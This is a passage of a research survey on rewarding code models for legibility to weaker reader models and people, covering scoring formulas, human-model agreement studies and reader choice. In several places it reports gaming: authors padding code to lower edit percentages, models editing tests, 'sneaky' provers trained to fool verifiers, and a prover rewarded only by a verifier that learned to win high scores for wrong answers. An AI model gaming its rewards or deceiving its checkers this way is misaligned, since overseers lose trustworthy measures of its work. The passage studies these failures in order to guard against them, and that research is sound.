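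### Modifying: make a requested change

In the third task, the reader receives the program and a change request, and edits the code. For the bit-counting functions, the request might be to add an option to count only the 1s in even-numbered positions. The plain loop needs only a small edit because it already has a `position` variable. The trick erases each 1 without recording where it was, so the reader has to add new logic.

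Two sets of hidden tests score the edit. One covers the new option and the other covers the old behaviour, which should still work when nobody selects the option. Over K change requests, the score is:

```text
MODIFY(y) = (1 / K) × Σₖ newₖ × oldₖ
```

Each factor is 1 if all the tests in its set pass and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies them, a reader that adds the option but breaks ordinary counting scores 0 for that request. The reader must also be unable to change the tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) handles a similar risk in training agents to repair code by giving zero reward for a repair that makes forbidden changes to the tests.

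*MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind. It defines the effort of maintaining a program as the total effort of all its future changes, with later changes counting for less. Because nobody can simulate every future, the benchmark averages the effort over single changes of four kinds: added functions, altered inputs and outputs, different data structures and better error handling. A fixed model such as GPT-4o-mini makes each change.

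On one set of problems, the modifying model succeeded within five attempts in 35.5% of cases when GPT-4o-mini had written the original program directly, and in 50.5% when GPT-4o-mini had used a pipeline of agents that plan the program's structure first. Slightly more of the pipeline's original programs were correct, which may explain a little of the gain.

If only tests determine the score, the reader can ignore the program and write a new one. Scoring the size of the edit as well would discourage this. Wang and colleagues prefer to measure the percentage of lines changed, which fell from 140% to 29.4% with the pipeline. But the number of changed lines rose from 17 to 19, and the percentage fell because the programs had become much longer. An author rewarded for a low percentage could therefore get one by padding the program, so the number of changed lines is a safer measure for training.

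Modifying is also the most expensive task, especially in realistic software. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents extended their own programs step by step, and GPT 5.4 Mini, one of the cheaper models, cost $0.45 per step. At that price, making four change requests for each of eight candidates would cost $14.40 for a single training problem.

### What happens when agents build on existing code

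Several studies from 2026 score code by whether a later agent can extend it. They don't train any models, but they indicate what a score based on modifying code would detect.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of selected functions from real software and had an agent write them again. The agent then attempted the same follow-on task twice, once starting from the human version and once from its own. It did worse on its own code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 percentage points.

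Standard measures of the first version's complexity and length did not explain which starting point did better. The clearest signal in the code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. For instance, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human one would stop with an error, a difference the existing tests didn't detect. A modifying score would penalise this maintenance problem, even though it concerns behaviour more than readability.

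Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these two causes more directly. They took sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change from two starting points, the developers' earlier work and the agent's own. Over 1,996 pairs, the agents' completion rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work than when they built on the developers'. When the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points.

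Most of this disadvantage came from existing faults in the agent's earlier work, which was failing tests before the new task began in 68% of cases. When that work passed every test and the agent had not already solved the new task by accident, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better).

The two studies don't fully agree, because Patel and colleagues also started from code that passed its existing tests and still found a gap. The studies used different models and tasks, and both ran each case only once. In both, the same model wrote the earlier code and extended it. Together they suggest that inherited faults affect a strong agent more than the way the code is written. A reward based on how well a model modifies the code would therefore mostly measure correctness unless the trainers first excluded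 programs that fail their tests. It might also need a weaker reader to detect differences in clarity.

Longer sequences make inherited faults a bigger problem. In SlopCodeBench, the best model passed every test at 14.8% of steps and the tests for the newest feature at 28.1%. Orlanski and colleagues report both figures because an early mistake can make the code fail the old tests at every later step. A reward based on a long sequence would punish the same fault repeatedly, which is a reason to score single changes, as Wang and colleagues do. Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling agents to write better code, which made the first version tidier but did not slow the decline.

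Other measures take less compute but are less direct. *SWE-CI* (2026) found that AI-written code tended to look clean to a style checker yet did worse than human code on the maintainability index, a formula that combines measures of complexity and size. The index is itself doubtful, because Wang and colleagues found cases where it improved while complexity got worse and later changes failed more often. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) instead uses small tasks with executable checks on the structure of the resulting code. These checks need no second agent, but somebody has to decide in advance what good structure looks like for each task.

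### Subtracting what the reader could do without the code

A model can score high even if the code didn't help it. Allamanis and colleagues tested this by replacing the description with "TODO: Implement." On HumanEval, a small model called Gemini Nano 2 scored 18.9% with descriptions and 15.2% without them. Function names such as `is_palindrome` had already revealed much of the answer.

The remedy is to run each task twice and subtract:

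```text
LIFT(y) = score with the specification, function name and code
        − score with the specification and function name only
```

In the second run of the checking task, the reader can't tell the versions apart, so the baseline is 0.5. For modifying, the reader has to write the changed program from scratch.

Suppose a reader explains an easy program correctly 98% of the time with the code and 97% without it. For a harder program, the figures are 60% and 10%. The easy program has the higher raw score, even though its code barely helped the reader. Subtracting the score without the code gives a lift of 0.01 for the easy program and 0.50 for the harder one.

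In the explaining task, a reader given a complete specification could copy it into the description without reading the code. The specification should therefore be a single vague line, and the hidden tests should cover details that can only be learned from the code.

Names throughout a program affect how well models understand it, not just the function's name. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues replaced the names in programs with meaningless ones and left the behaviour unchanged. GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. For short competition programs, whose names reveal little anyway, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Average accuracy at predicting the outputs of the class-based programs also fell, from 85.7% to 76.1%, even though names should be irrelevant to that task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021)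 had earlier reported a common failure in which a description followed the function's name and invented a problem unrelated to its code.

If the author chooses the function name, subtracting the baseline can reward a worse one. For example, a reader might correctly explain a program 95% of the time when its function is named `count_ones`, and 60% of the time from the name and a vague specification alone. If the function were named `f`, these figures might fall to 85% and 5%. The lift would rise from 0.35 to 0.80, so the worse name would earn a higher reward. The task should therefore specify the name, so that every candidate has the same baseline.

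The training algorithms described earlier compare candidates for the same task, so if all the candidates pass their tests, subtracting a shared baseline from their scores changes nothing. The baseline still matters for algorithms that compare scores across tasks and for reporting progress honestly. It also shows which problems are useless for this training because the reader does almost perfectly without the code.

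### One reward from three scores

The three lifts now have to be combined with correctness. One simple formula is:

```text
reward(y) = pass(y) × [1 + a × LIFT_explain + b × LIFT_check + c × LIFT_modify]
```

Here pass(y) is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, so a program that fails scores zero, however clear it is. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. A lift can be negative, because confusing code can leave the reader worse off than no code at all. The 1 inside the brackets keeps a correct but confusing program from scoring below a wrong one.

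The following numbers for the two bit-counting functions are invented. They illustrate the case of a reader who knows the trick well enough to explain it but finds it awkward to change.

| Task | Without code | Trick | Plain loop | Trick's lift | Loop's lift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explain | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Check | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Modify | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

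With equal weights, the trick scores 1.25 and the plain loop 1.30, so training favours the loop. If explaining has a weight of 0.8 and the other tasks 0.1 each, the trick scores 1.32 and the loop 1.265, so training favours the trick. In general, the loop scores higher only if the weight on modifying is more than 0.4 times the weight on explaining. The version with `^` in place of `&` scores zero under any weights.

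Checking has no effect on this ranking at any weight, because both functions score the same on it. A task's influence depends on how much its score varies between candidates as well as on its weight. Masud and colleagues list sensitivity to weights among the difficulties of combined rewards, and here the weights determine which kind of program the author learns to write. The weights should reflect what people will do with the code. If nobody will change a program, the second set of weights may be reasonable.

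Chance can also reverse the order of the two functions. With three attempts per program, the explaining scores in this example have standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.21, both larger than the 0.10 gap between the functions. Any single comparison is therefore unreliable, though training averages out some of this noise over many problems.

Some training methods already reward a second quality only in correct programs. *ReCode* (2025) adds a reward for good reasoning only when the resulting code works, partly to stop the model from exploiting the reasoning score. The added reward also restores a learning signal when every candidate passes.

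*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) comes closer to legibility training. A grading agent inspects the candidates that pass their tests, runs further checks and ranks them by quality, and the model writing the code learns more from the better ones. Compared with rewarding tests alone, this improved pass rates later in training on one benchmark and reduced the number of steps agents took. But the ranking is still a judgement of quality, so the grading agent can overrate code that merely looks maintainable.

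### Which scores have trained a model

Researchers have used versions of all three scores as training rewards, though mostly for tasks other than writing code. In chemistry, *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model when a second model can recover the original input from its output. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) rewards a model for writing review comments that another model can implement. This resembles the modifying task, except that the model learns to write better comments on code it didn't write.

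| Score | What researchers have trained with it | What they have evaluated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain, by rebuilding | Chemistry models | Code models and students |
| Explain, by questions about execution | Models that read code | Models that read code |
| Check | Writers of mathematical solutions | Mathematical solutions |
| Modify | Writers of review comments | Programs written by AI and by people |

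None of the training uses in the table rewards an author for writing code that a weaker reader can use. The formulas for such a reward are proposals that combine parts that have worked separately.

### What the same work asks of a person

Explaining is closest to what a reviewer does when trying to grasp the intent of a change. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues increasingly described this as their job. Explaining requires finding the purpose behind the steps, but the rebuilding test gives too much credit to people and models that only paraphrase them. The practical advantage is that students and models can take the same test, so researchers can compare them directly.

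Checking requires closer attention to detail. A person has to trace values and hold them in mind, while a model can look back at the whole program at every step. Long code made of simple pieces may therefore be easier for the model to check than for people. A person who has checked one faulty copy of a program also learns where to look in the next, so each person should see only one version. A fixed model doesn't have this problem because it starts afresh every time.

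Modifying is the most complete test for a person and the closest to a maintainer's work, because it requires understanding the code's purpose, finding the right place to edit and anticipating what else might break. It is also the hardest test to run with people. Patel and colleagues left out the condition in which people extend agent-written code because it would have required recruiting many developers, whose familiarity with each project would have been hard to control.

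## Do weaker models and people find the same code hard?

Rewarding code that a weaker model can understand can help people only if what makes code hard for the model also makes it hard for people. Researchers can check this before training by giving the same existing programs to models and people and comparing the results. The studies so far find some agreement, but it is weaker than it appears from their headline figures, and it depends heavily on the task the model is given.

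### The agreement that training needs

The author model's reward depends on how its program compares with other programs for the same task, so the reader model and people need to agree on which of two solutions to a task is easier to understand. Most studies only measure whether models and people find the same programs hard across a mixed collection, which is a looser kind of agreement. They often report a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

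The following success rates are invented, and show how the looser kind of agreement can mislead.

| Program | People | Reader model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy task, plain version | 90% | 85% |
| Easy task, cryptic version | 80% | 95% |
| Hard task, plain version | 50% | 35% |
| Hard task, cryptic version | 40% | 45% |

The rank correlation is 0.6 because both readers do better on the easy task. But on each task the model does better with the cryptic version, so the reward would train the author to write code that people find harder.

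### Nine models and 63 people

Rong and colleagues made the most direct comparison with tested human understanding. They reused the 444 assessments of Java snippets in which students and professional developers had often overestimated their own understanding. The researchers therefore ignored what people claimed and counted a snippet as understood if the reader answered at least half of its questions correctly. They note that none of the 121 automatic metrics previously tested on this dataset correlated significantly with either claimed or tested understanding.

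The nine models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and six smaller open models. The researchers used four measures of whether a model understood a snippet.

| Measure | What the model does | When it counts as understanding the snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answers the same multiple-choice questions as the people, 50 times each | Enough of its majority answers are right |
| Consistency | Summarises the snippet 50 times | The summaries are similar enough to one another |
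| Reference | Summarises the snippet 50 times | The summaries are similar enough to one by a stronger model |
| Judge | Summarises the snippet 50 times | A stronger model judges at least half of the summaries correct |

The last three need no hand-written questions, so they could score new code automatically. For the consistency measure, the researchers used half of the summaries to set the required similarity and the other half to test it. They chose a level that about 90% of the snippets would pass, so most code was bound to count as understandable by this measure.

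They then compared each model's verdicts with the people's and reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of snippets the model passed that people had understood. *Recall* is the share of snippets people had understood that the model passed. Rong and colleagues describe the scores as partial to moderate alignment.

A model that passes every snippet has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of snippets that people understood. The results tables imply that this share was about 57%, so the F1 score of such a model is:

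```text
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 0.57 × 1 / (0.57 + 1)
   = 0.726
```

Five of the nine models scored exactly 72.6% on the reference measure, each with 100% recall. The best score for any model on any of the four measures was 72.7%, so no model did noticeably better than answering "understandable" every time. The article's text gives the share of understandable snippets as 82%, which doesn't fit its own tables and would raise the score for always answering "understandable" to 90%.

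Rong and colleagues also point out that their models beat earlier machine-learning predictors, which had F1 scores of 60% to 66%. However, a predictor that always answers yes also beats those earlier predictors.

The AUC is harder to inflate in this way. It is the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen snippet that people understood higher than one they didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three of the five models that passed everything had an AUC of 0.50, and the highest in the main comparison was 0.586.

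The same arithmetic undermines the article's main finding, that models align most closely with professional developers. The next table gives the score of each model that passed every snippet, and the share of snippets understood that the score implies.

| Human readers | F1 for always saying yes | Implied share understood |
|---|---:|---:|
| Undergraduates | 59.2% | 42% |
| Master's students | 65.4% | 49% |
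| PhD students | 76.9% | 62% |
| Professional developers | 86.4% | 76% |

These models gave the same verdicts throughout, so their scores increase down the table only because the more experienced groups understood more of the code. The best score against professionals on any measure was 87.4%, one point above what always saying yes would score.

Rong and colleagues acknowledge that the overall AUCs are weak, but argue that mixing readers with different levels of experience hides a real signal. When they separated the groups, the AUC for undergraduates and master's students stayed near 0.5. For professionals, one model's AUC reached 0.706 on the reference measure and 0.743 on the consistency measure.

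Both figures are maximums. The researchers varied how similar the summaries had to be and reported, for each model, the threshold that gave the highest AUC. On the reference measure, these thresholds ranged from 0.42 to 0.70. The researchers report no test of them on new data.

Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate how good it is. If a measure has no predictive value (a true AUC of 0.50) and each estimate has a standard error of 0.08, the best of ten independent estimates will average about 0.62. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so ten thresholds amount to fewer than ten independent tries, but the search also covered nine models and several measures. There may still be a real signal among professionals, since the same search found little among most of the students. Measuring its size would require fixing the threshold in advance and testing it on new readers.

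Part of the problem is that the snippets were too easy for the stronger models. GPT-4o passed the questions on 96.5% of the snippets that people understood, but also on nearly all of those that they didn't. If a reader passes every program, an author can't learn from it which ones are clearer. CodeLlama, one of the weakest models, passed fewer than a tenth of the snippets, and people had understood 78.6% of those, compared with 57% overall. A useful weak reader might produce results like these, but CodeLlama's may be luck, because StarCoder2 passed about as few snippets and people had understood only 56.3% of them.

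Telling a strong model to act like a novice didn't reliably help. Rong and colleagues told models to answer as a bachelor's student, a master's student, a PhD student or a senior engineer. GPT-3.5's score on the questions rose from 63.6% to 69.7% against undergraduates but fell from 86.7% to 71.9% against professionals. Many other scores barely changed.

### Several versions of the same function

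The study by Le and colleagues is more relevant to training because it used several versions of each program. They made four harder versions of each of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. One had meaningless names and another misleading ones. A third had *flattened* control flow, meaning the code was cut into blocks and an extra variable determined which block ran next. The last combined flattening with meaningless names. The 50 students had predicted what a function would return for a given input, and seven models did the same task under 21 prompts.

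Across all versions of all functions, rank correlations with the students were 0.30 to 0.47 for the four models trained to reason step by step and 0.02 to 0.10 for the other three.

The model with the highest correlation, Phi-4 Mini, got only about 4% of its answers right. It tended to succeed on programs that students also found easier, but it would make a poor reader for training because, with one attempt per program, nearly every candidate would score zero. The most accurate model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters, got between 52% and 64% right depending on the version and had a correlation of 0.37. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers capped the length of its answers, so this kind of reader also takes a lot of compute to run.

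These correlations reflect both differences between functions and differences between versions of the same function. The average accuracy for each version separates the two. The table compares the students with the two most accurate models.

| Version of the code | Students | DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | SmolLM3 (3B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
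| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Flattened control flow | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Flattened, with meaningless names | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

Flattening the control flow hurt both the students and the models, and training could exploit this kind of agreement. But misleading names lowered the two models' scores by 11 to 12 percentage points and the students' scores by only 2 to 3. The most experienced students even did better with misleading names than with the original ones (55.6% against 40.5%). Le and colleagues suggest that these students relied on the structure of the code instead of the names. The rise may be partly due to chance because the group was small, but no model showed a similar rise.

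A reward from either of these models would therefore give names more weight than these students did. Accurate names do help people, but an author could earn most of the reward by choosing better names while leaving a tangled structure as it is.

### Small patterns that mislead programmers

Psychologists of programming already have a set of paired examples. *Atoms of confusion* are tiny fragments of code that programmers often misread, each paired with an equivalent that they misread less often. In C++, a zero at the start of a whole number means the number is in base 8, so `013` is eleven, but many people will read it as thirteen. Dan Gopstein and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 and later found about one atom per 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel.

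The two versions do the same thing, so they allow the comparison that training requires. In *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) took code from three widely used C++ libraries and created pairs that differed by a single confusing pattern, or atom. In one task, the models predicted the output of five programs per atom, each with and without the pattern.

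| Pattern | ChatGPT, clear version | ChatGPT, confusing version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unusual number notation, such as `013` | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Older, cryptic way of restricting templates | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing curly braces | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

GitHub Copilot's score fell from five to four on both number notation and missing braces. Several other patterns had no effect on any model, including reliance on operator precedence and variables that change in the middle of an expression, both of which are known to confuse people.

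None of these results is firm, because each pattern had only five programs. Even if number notation made no difference, ChatGPT's three mistakes would all fall on the confusing versions about one time in twelve. The result is more believable because models made the same error in a second task, sometimes reading base-8 numbers as decimal when they explained the code.

That second task matters more for the reward. van de Wetering and colleagues had the models explain 20 samples per pattern and graded the explanations by hand. Accuracy was 100% for almost every pattern and fell only to 90% for number notation. If those grades had been the reward, a model writing confusing code would have received almost the same reward as one writing clear code.

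Explaining code may therefore be too easy a task to guide training, at least with capable readers. The researchers suggest that models have seen so many descriptions of code that they can recognise a familiar pattern without working out exactly what the code does. A weaker reader would make more mistakes, and rebuilding the program from the reader's explanation would catch a misread number that a lenient grader might miss. But anyone rewarding explanations should first check that the chosen reader does worse on confusing versions than on clear ones. Predicting outputs looks like a more sensitive test, although it doesn't show whether the reader knows what the code is for.

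When asked to remove the atoms, models succeeded for most patterns, usually without breaking the libraries' tests. The main exceptions were patterns that required understanding the surrounding code, such as a variable that serves two purposes. An author model can therefore often write the clearer version already, and the reward only has to train it to choose that version.

### Layout matters to people, structure to both

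Layout is the clearest example of something that helps people but barely affects models. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, removed indentation, line breaks and spaces wherever the language allowed it, then asked ten models to fill in a missing piece of the program. In Java, C++ and C#, this can put a whole class on one line. In Python, which needs its line breaks and indentation, they removed only spaces.

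No model's success rate fell by more than 4.2 percentage points in any language, and none of the drops was statistically significant. A few scores rose, such as GPT-4o's in Python, from 66.4% to 71.5%. The models are now old, and the researchers did not test their assumption that layout helps people, though it seems reasonable for code without line breaks.

A reader model of this kind would give the author no reason to format its code well. The author might do so anyway, because models tended to produce conventional formatting even when the code they were given had none. The training system can also run an automatic formatter on every program before anyone reads it. A formatter cannot fix poor structure or supply a missing explanation, so it would be more serious if the reader model failed to notice those problems.

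Code structure seems to matter to both models and people. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains patterns such as deeply nested logic or functions with too many arguments. The same group had earlier found that CodeHealth matched human judgements of maintainability well. They asked models to *refactor* 5,000 Python solutions to programming contests, which means improving the code without changing what it does. They then ran each problem's tests to see whether the model had broken anything.

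Five mid-sized models, with roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters, all broke fewer programs when the original code was healthy, by 8.6 to 15.1 percentage points. For example, Google's Gemma broke 44% of the healthy programs and 59% of the unhealthy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% and 16%, and the coding agent Claude Code broke 4% and 5%. Neither of the Claude differences was statistically significant, though both tests used only 1,000 programs.

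The pattern supports two choices in the proposed method. One is using weaker models as readers, which may work better than using strong ones because weaker models were more sensitive to bad structure. The other is having readers modify code, which seems to expose difficulties that don't show up when they only explain it.

This evidence is indirect, because the study did not test how well people understood the programs. The programs also solved different problems, and harder problems may lead both to messier code and to more mistakes when a model edits it. Borg and colleagues limited the programs to between 60 and 120 lines, which partly controls for size but not for difficulty. CodeHealth also predicted individual failures poorly. Simple models that combined it with two other measures had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.57. Two of the researchers work at CodeScene, whose product includes CodeHealth.

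### Measuring a model's surprise

All these tests require a model to do something with the code. It takes less compute to measure how well the model predicts each piece of the program from what comes before it. A piece is surprising if the model gave it a low probability, and the usual measure of this is *perplexity*. If people struggle with the same pieces, a model could locate confusing code in a single pass.

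*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared this surprise with recordings of brain activity from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 24 programmers read short Java snippets, some with atoms of confusion and some with the clearer equivalents, while researchers tracked their eyes and the electrical activity of their brains. Confusing code produced a stronger signal at the front of the head, roughly 400 to 800 milliseconds after the reader's eyes reached it. The same signal appears when people read a sentence that ends in an unexpected but plausible way.

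The confusing fragments were harder for the model to predict than their clear counterparts. Among the confusing fragments, those that were harder to predict also tended to produce a stronger brain response, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Among the clear fragments, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Several smaller models, down to 1.3 billion parameters, gave very similar results.

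This is encouraging for weak readers, but a programmer whose brain responds to an unexpected line may still read it correctly. Human performance provides some support too. Abdelsalam and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan in which programmers answered questions about different versions of snippets that did the same thing. They were slower and less accurate on the versions to which a language model assigned lower probability.

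Borg and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found no meaningful relationship between a model's surprise and CodeHealth, probably because they averaged surprise over whole files. An atom of confusion may be only two or three symbols long, so its effect disappears in an average over a hundred lines.

In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) avoided such averages by measuring surprise separately in different parts of a program, such as the start of each name or the value assigned to a variable. They combined five such measurements with four traditional ones, such as the number of operators per line, and two measurements of how closely the program's parts are related in meaning. They then used these eleven numbers in a simple formula to predict the readability ratings that people had given to 1,100 snippets in six datasets.

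The formula's average rank correlation with the ratings was 0.631, or 0.541 without the measurements of surprise. Those measurements came from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, yet the formula did better than asking GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model, to rate the code directly. GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation averaged 0.537 and ranged from 0.206 on one dataset to 0.759 on another. It gave 18 points out of 20 to one snippet that 121 people had rated at 2.6 out of 5 on average. It had identified a vague name, unexplained numbers and a very long line, but hardly lowered the score for them.

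The comparison favours measuring how a small model processes code over asking a large one to judge it. But Wang and Barr used all six datasets to choose their eleven measurements, so the formula may do worse on new data. More importantly, the ratings it predicts are opinions. People in the Java experiment overestimated their own understanding, and a formula that predicts ratings will reproduce that mistake.

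### From existing code to code written for the model

A rank correlation of 0.4 between a reader model and people would be useful if a better study found it among programs for the same task. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the correlation holds throughout, picking the program with the highest reader score out of eight raises that score by about 1.42 standard deviations on average, and raises human understanding by 0.4 times as much, or 0.57 standard deviations.

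This calculation applies to choosing among programs that the author already writes. Training changes which programs it writes, and the correlation may not hold for the new ones. Whether it does depends on why the weaker model and the people agreed about the original programs.

Weaker models and people may struggle with code for the same reason, such as having to keep track of many conditions at once when it is deeply nested. If so, less nesting helps both, no matter how strongly training rewards it.

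Another possibility is that the agreement is a by-product of how people write software. Programmers tend to repeat patterns that they and their colleagues find clear, so clear code becomes common, and models do well with what is common in their training data. In existing programs, a model's familiarity with a pattern is a fair guide to its clarity. But an author rewarded for familiarity can choose patterns that models know well and people find unclear, such as the bit-clearing trick.

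Measurements of surprise are especially vulnerable to this problem because they directly reward familiarity. The rest of Wang and Barr's formula has a similar weakness. Its traditional measurements include the number of operators per line and the length of the longest line. An author could improve both by splitting a confusing expression over several lines without making it any clearer. Even if the formula works well on code written without it in mind, it can fail on code written to score well. Wang and Barr nonetheless suggest using measurements like theirs to guide language model training.

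None of these studies trained an author against the reader or measurement it examined, so none of them can show which explanation is right. Testing a reader on existing code is still worthwhile because it takes little work and can rule out a bad reader. If a model does equally well on clear and confusing versions of the same program, its performance gives the author no training signal about clarity. If it does worse on the versions that people also find harder, training against it is worth trying, but people will have to be tested again on the programs the trained author writes.

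## Choosing the reader model and running the training

Even a reader model that does worse on confusing code can be too weak or too strong to train against. The author model gets no signal about clarity if the reader fails on every program, however clear, or succeeds on every program, however obscure.

### How weak the reader should be

The mathematics experiment covered the widest range of reader strengths. Kirchner and colleagues kept the prover the same and varied the verifier, measuring each model's strength by the computation used in its initial training.

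| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable training with a similar pattern throughout the range |
| Equal | Accurate solutions with poor legibility |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's writing became incoherent. Its solution to the problem about Shawna's father included repeated statements that it would define some useful concepts, gave the ages in dollars and ended with an answer of 385.

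Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this weak cannot check solutions at all. When the verifier is as strong as the prover, a sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes, and that verifier did not become harder to fool from one round to the next. The researchers can't rule out that poor settings caused both failures, because they tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data for the 1/1,000 verifier and reused it for the other sizes.

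Training followed a similar course with verifiers from 1/1,000 to 1/60, but in the main human study people judged only solutions from training with the 1/1,000 verifier. Nobody knows whether a stronger verifier in that range would have produced solutions that people judge more or less accurately. A stronger verifier would probably have been harder to fool. Provers trained only to deceive found no way to fool a 1/100 verifier after the first round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps, while some kept fooling the 1/1,000 verifier until late in the experiment.

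These ratios are a poor guide for other models and tasks. Kim and Lee trained with a verifier that had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, and they saw only limited improvement in legibility with a verifier a third of that size. The choice of reader should depend on how well it does the task, alone and with help.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested this directly on a small puzzle in which a verifier had to decide whether two graphs had the same structure. They could control how hard a pair the verifier could tell apart on its own. A trained prover made the most difference to verifiers that could not do the task alone but could learn to do it with the prover's help.

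For code, this suggests testing the candidate readers before training. The trainers collect problems that each have a clear and a confusing solution, and measure how often each reader completes the tasks. The figures below are invented.

| Candidate reader | Without the code | Confusing version | Clear version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Medium | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Large | 85% | 97% | 98% |

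Only the medium reader's figures differ enough between the two versions to train on. On harder problems, the large reader's figures might look like the medium reader's, so the trainers should repeat the trial whenever they change the problem set.

### Small models agree with one another

A trial like this would matter less if all small models gave similar verdicts. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found that small models agree closely, at least about written reasoning. The study collected 84,396 reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer) from 12 open models on problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission tests.

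They showed a weaker model the beginning of a trace and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings to measure how much the trace helped on average over its whole length. They used only problems that all the stronger models had solved, so a trace could not score badly just because its answer was wrong.

More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. This fits the finding that training for correctness can damage legibility, but the tendency is weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and the overall rankings of the 12 models correlate at only about −0.17. The models also differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the comparison can't show that training for accuracy made the traces less helpful.

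The two weak readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, come from different companies, yet their rankings of the 12 models correlated at about 0.90. Somewhat stronger readers gave similar rankings. This agreement does not by itself show that legibility is a property of the text that any reader, including a person, will detect.

Agreement between two small models doesn't show that they judge code as people would. The models can agree almost perfectly with each other and not at all with people, because they share traits that people lack. Both learned by predicting text, much of it probably the same, so they are likely to predict the same patterns easily. Both can also refer back to thousands of words, far more than a person can hold in memory.

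Roytburg and colleagues did not test people, and they acknowledge that legibility for weak models could differ from legibility for humans. Trace length is one reason it could. Longer traces tended to help the weak models more, with a correlation of 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B, whose traces averaged 5,716 tokens (pieces of words), ranked second for helpfulness, while Gemma-3-12B, whose traces averaged 686, ranked seventh. A person with 45 seconds, like the contractors in the mathematics experiment, could not read 5,716 tokens.

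The 0.90 figure also describes rankings of models, with each model's score averaged over thousands of traces. Training the author model instead requires ranking eight programs for the same problem. Averaging removes most of the noise from a comparison of models, so two readers could agree about which models write helpful traces and still disagree about many individual pairs of traces.

Finally, text that helps a reader model finish a task doesn't always help it find mistakes. In mathematics, weak models judged a trace's correctness more accurately when it came from a model whose traces ranked high for helpfulness. In the science questions, that relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length, probably because checking those traces required facts that the weak models didn't know. This is a reason to score checking separately from explaining and modifying.

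### Frozen or retrained

The simplest option is to leave the reader unchanged throughout training. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the author and a 3-billion-parameter model as the reader. They cut off the author's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and the reader had to continue from there. The author earned 1 point if the reader reached the right answer, but only 0.1 if its own answer was right.

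The author trained to be useful to the reader solved 77.0% of 500 competition problems, compared with 76.2% after training for correctness alone. With an author from the Llama family, accuracy fell to 45.0%, compared with 50.0% after correctness-only training. The reader became better at finishing the first author's partial solutions. Under correctness-only training, this ability declined late in the run, much as human accuracy did in the original experiment.

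However, Lee and colleagues measured the improvement with the same reader that had set the reward, and they did not test people. The author model may have learned to reason more clearly, or merely in a way that suited that reader. Their comparison of readers gives some support to the second possibility. The Qwen author model reached 77.6% and 77.0% with two Qwen readers but only 74.0% with a Llama reader. Models from the same family may reason in similar ways, which would make it easier to continue each other's work, but differences between training runs could also explain a gap of three points.

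A frozen reader is riskier when its rating is the reward. In a side experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct. With enough training, the prover learned to get high scores for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Having the reader explain or modify code is safer in this respect because hidden tests grade the reader's output, so an author can't earn the reward by making the reader confident.

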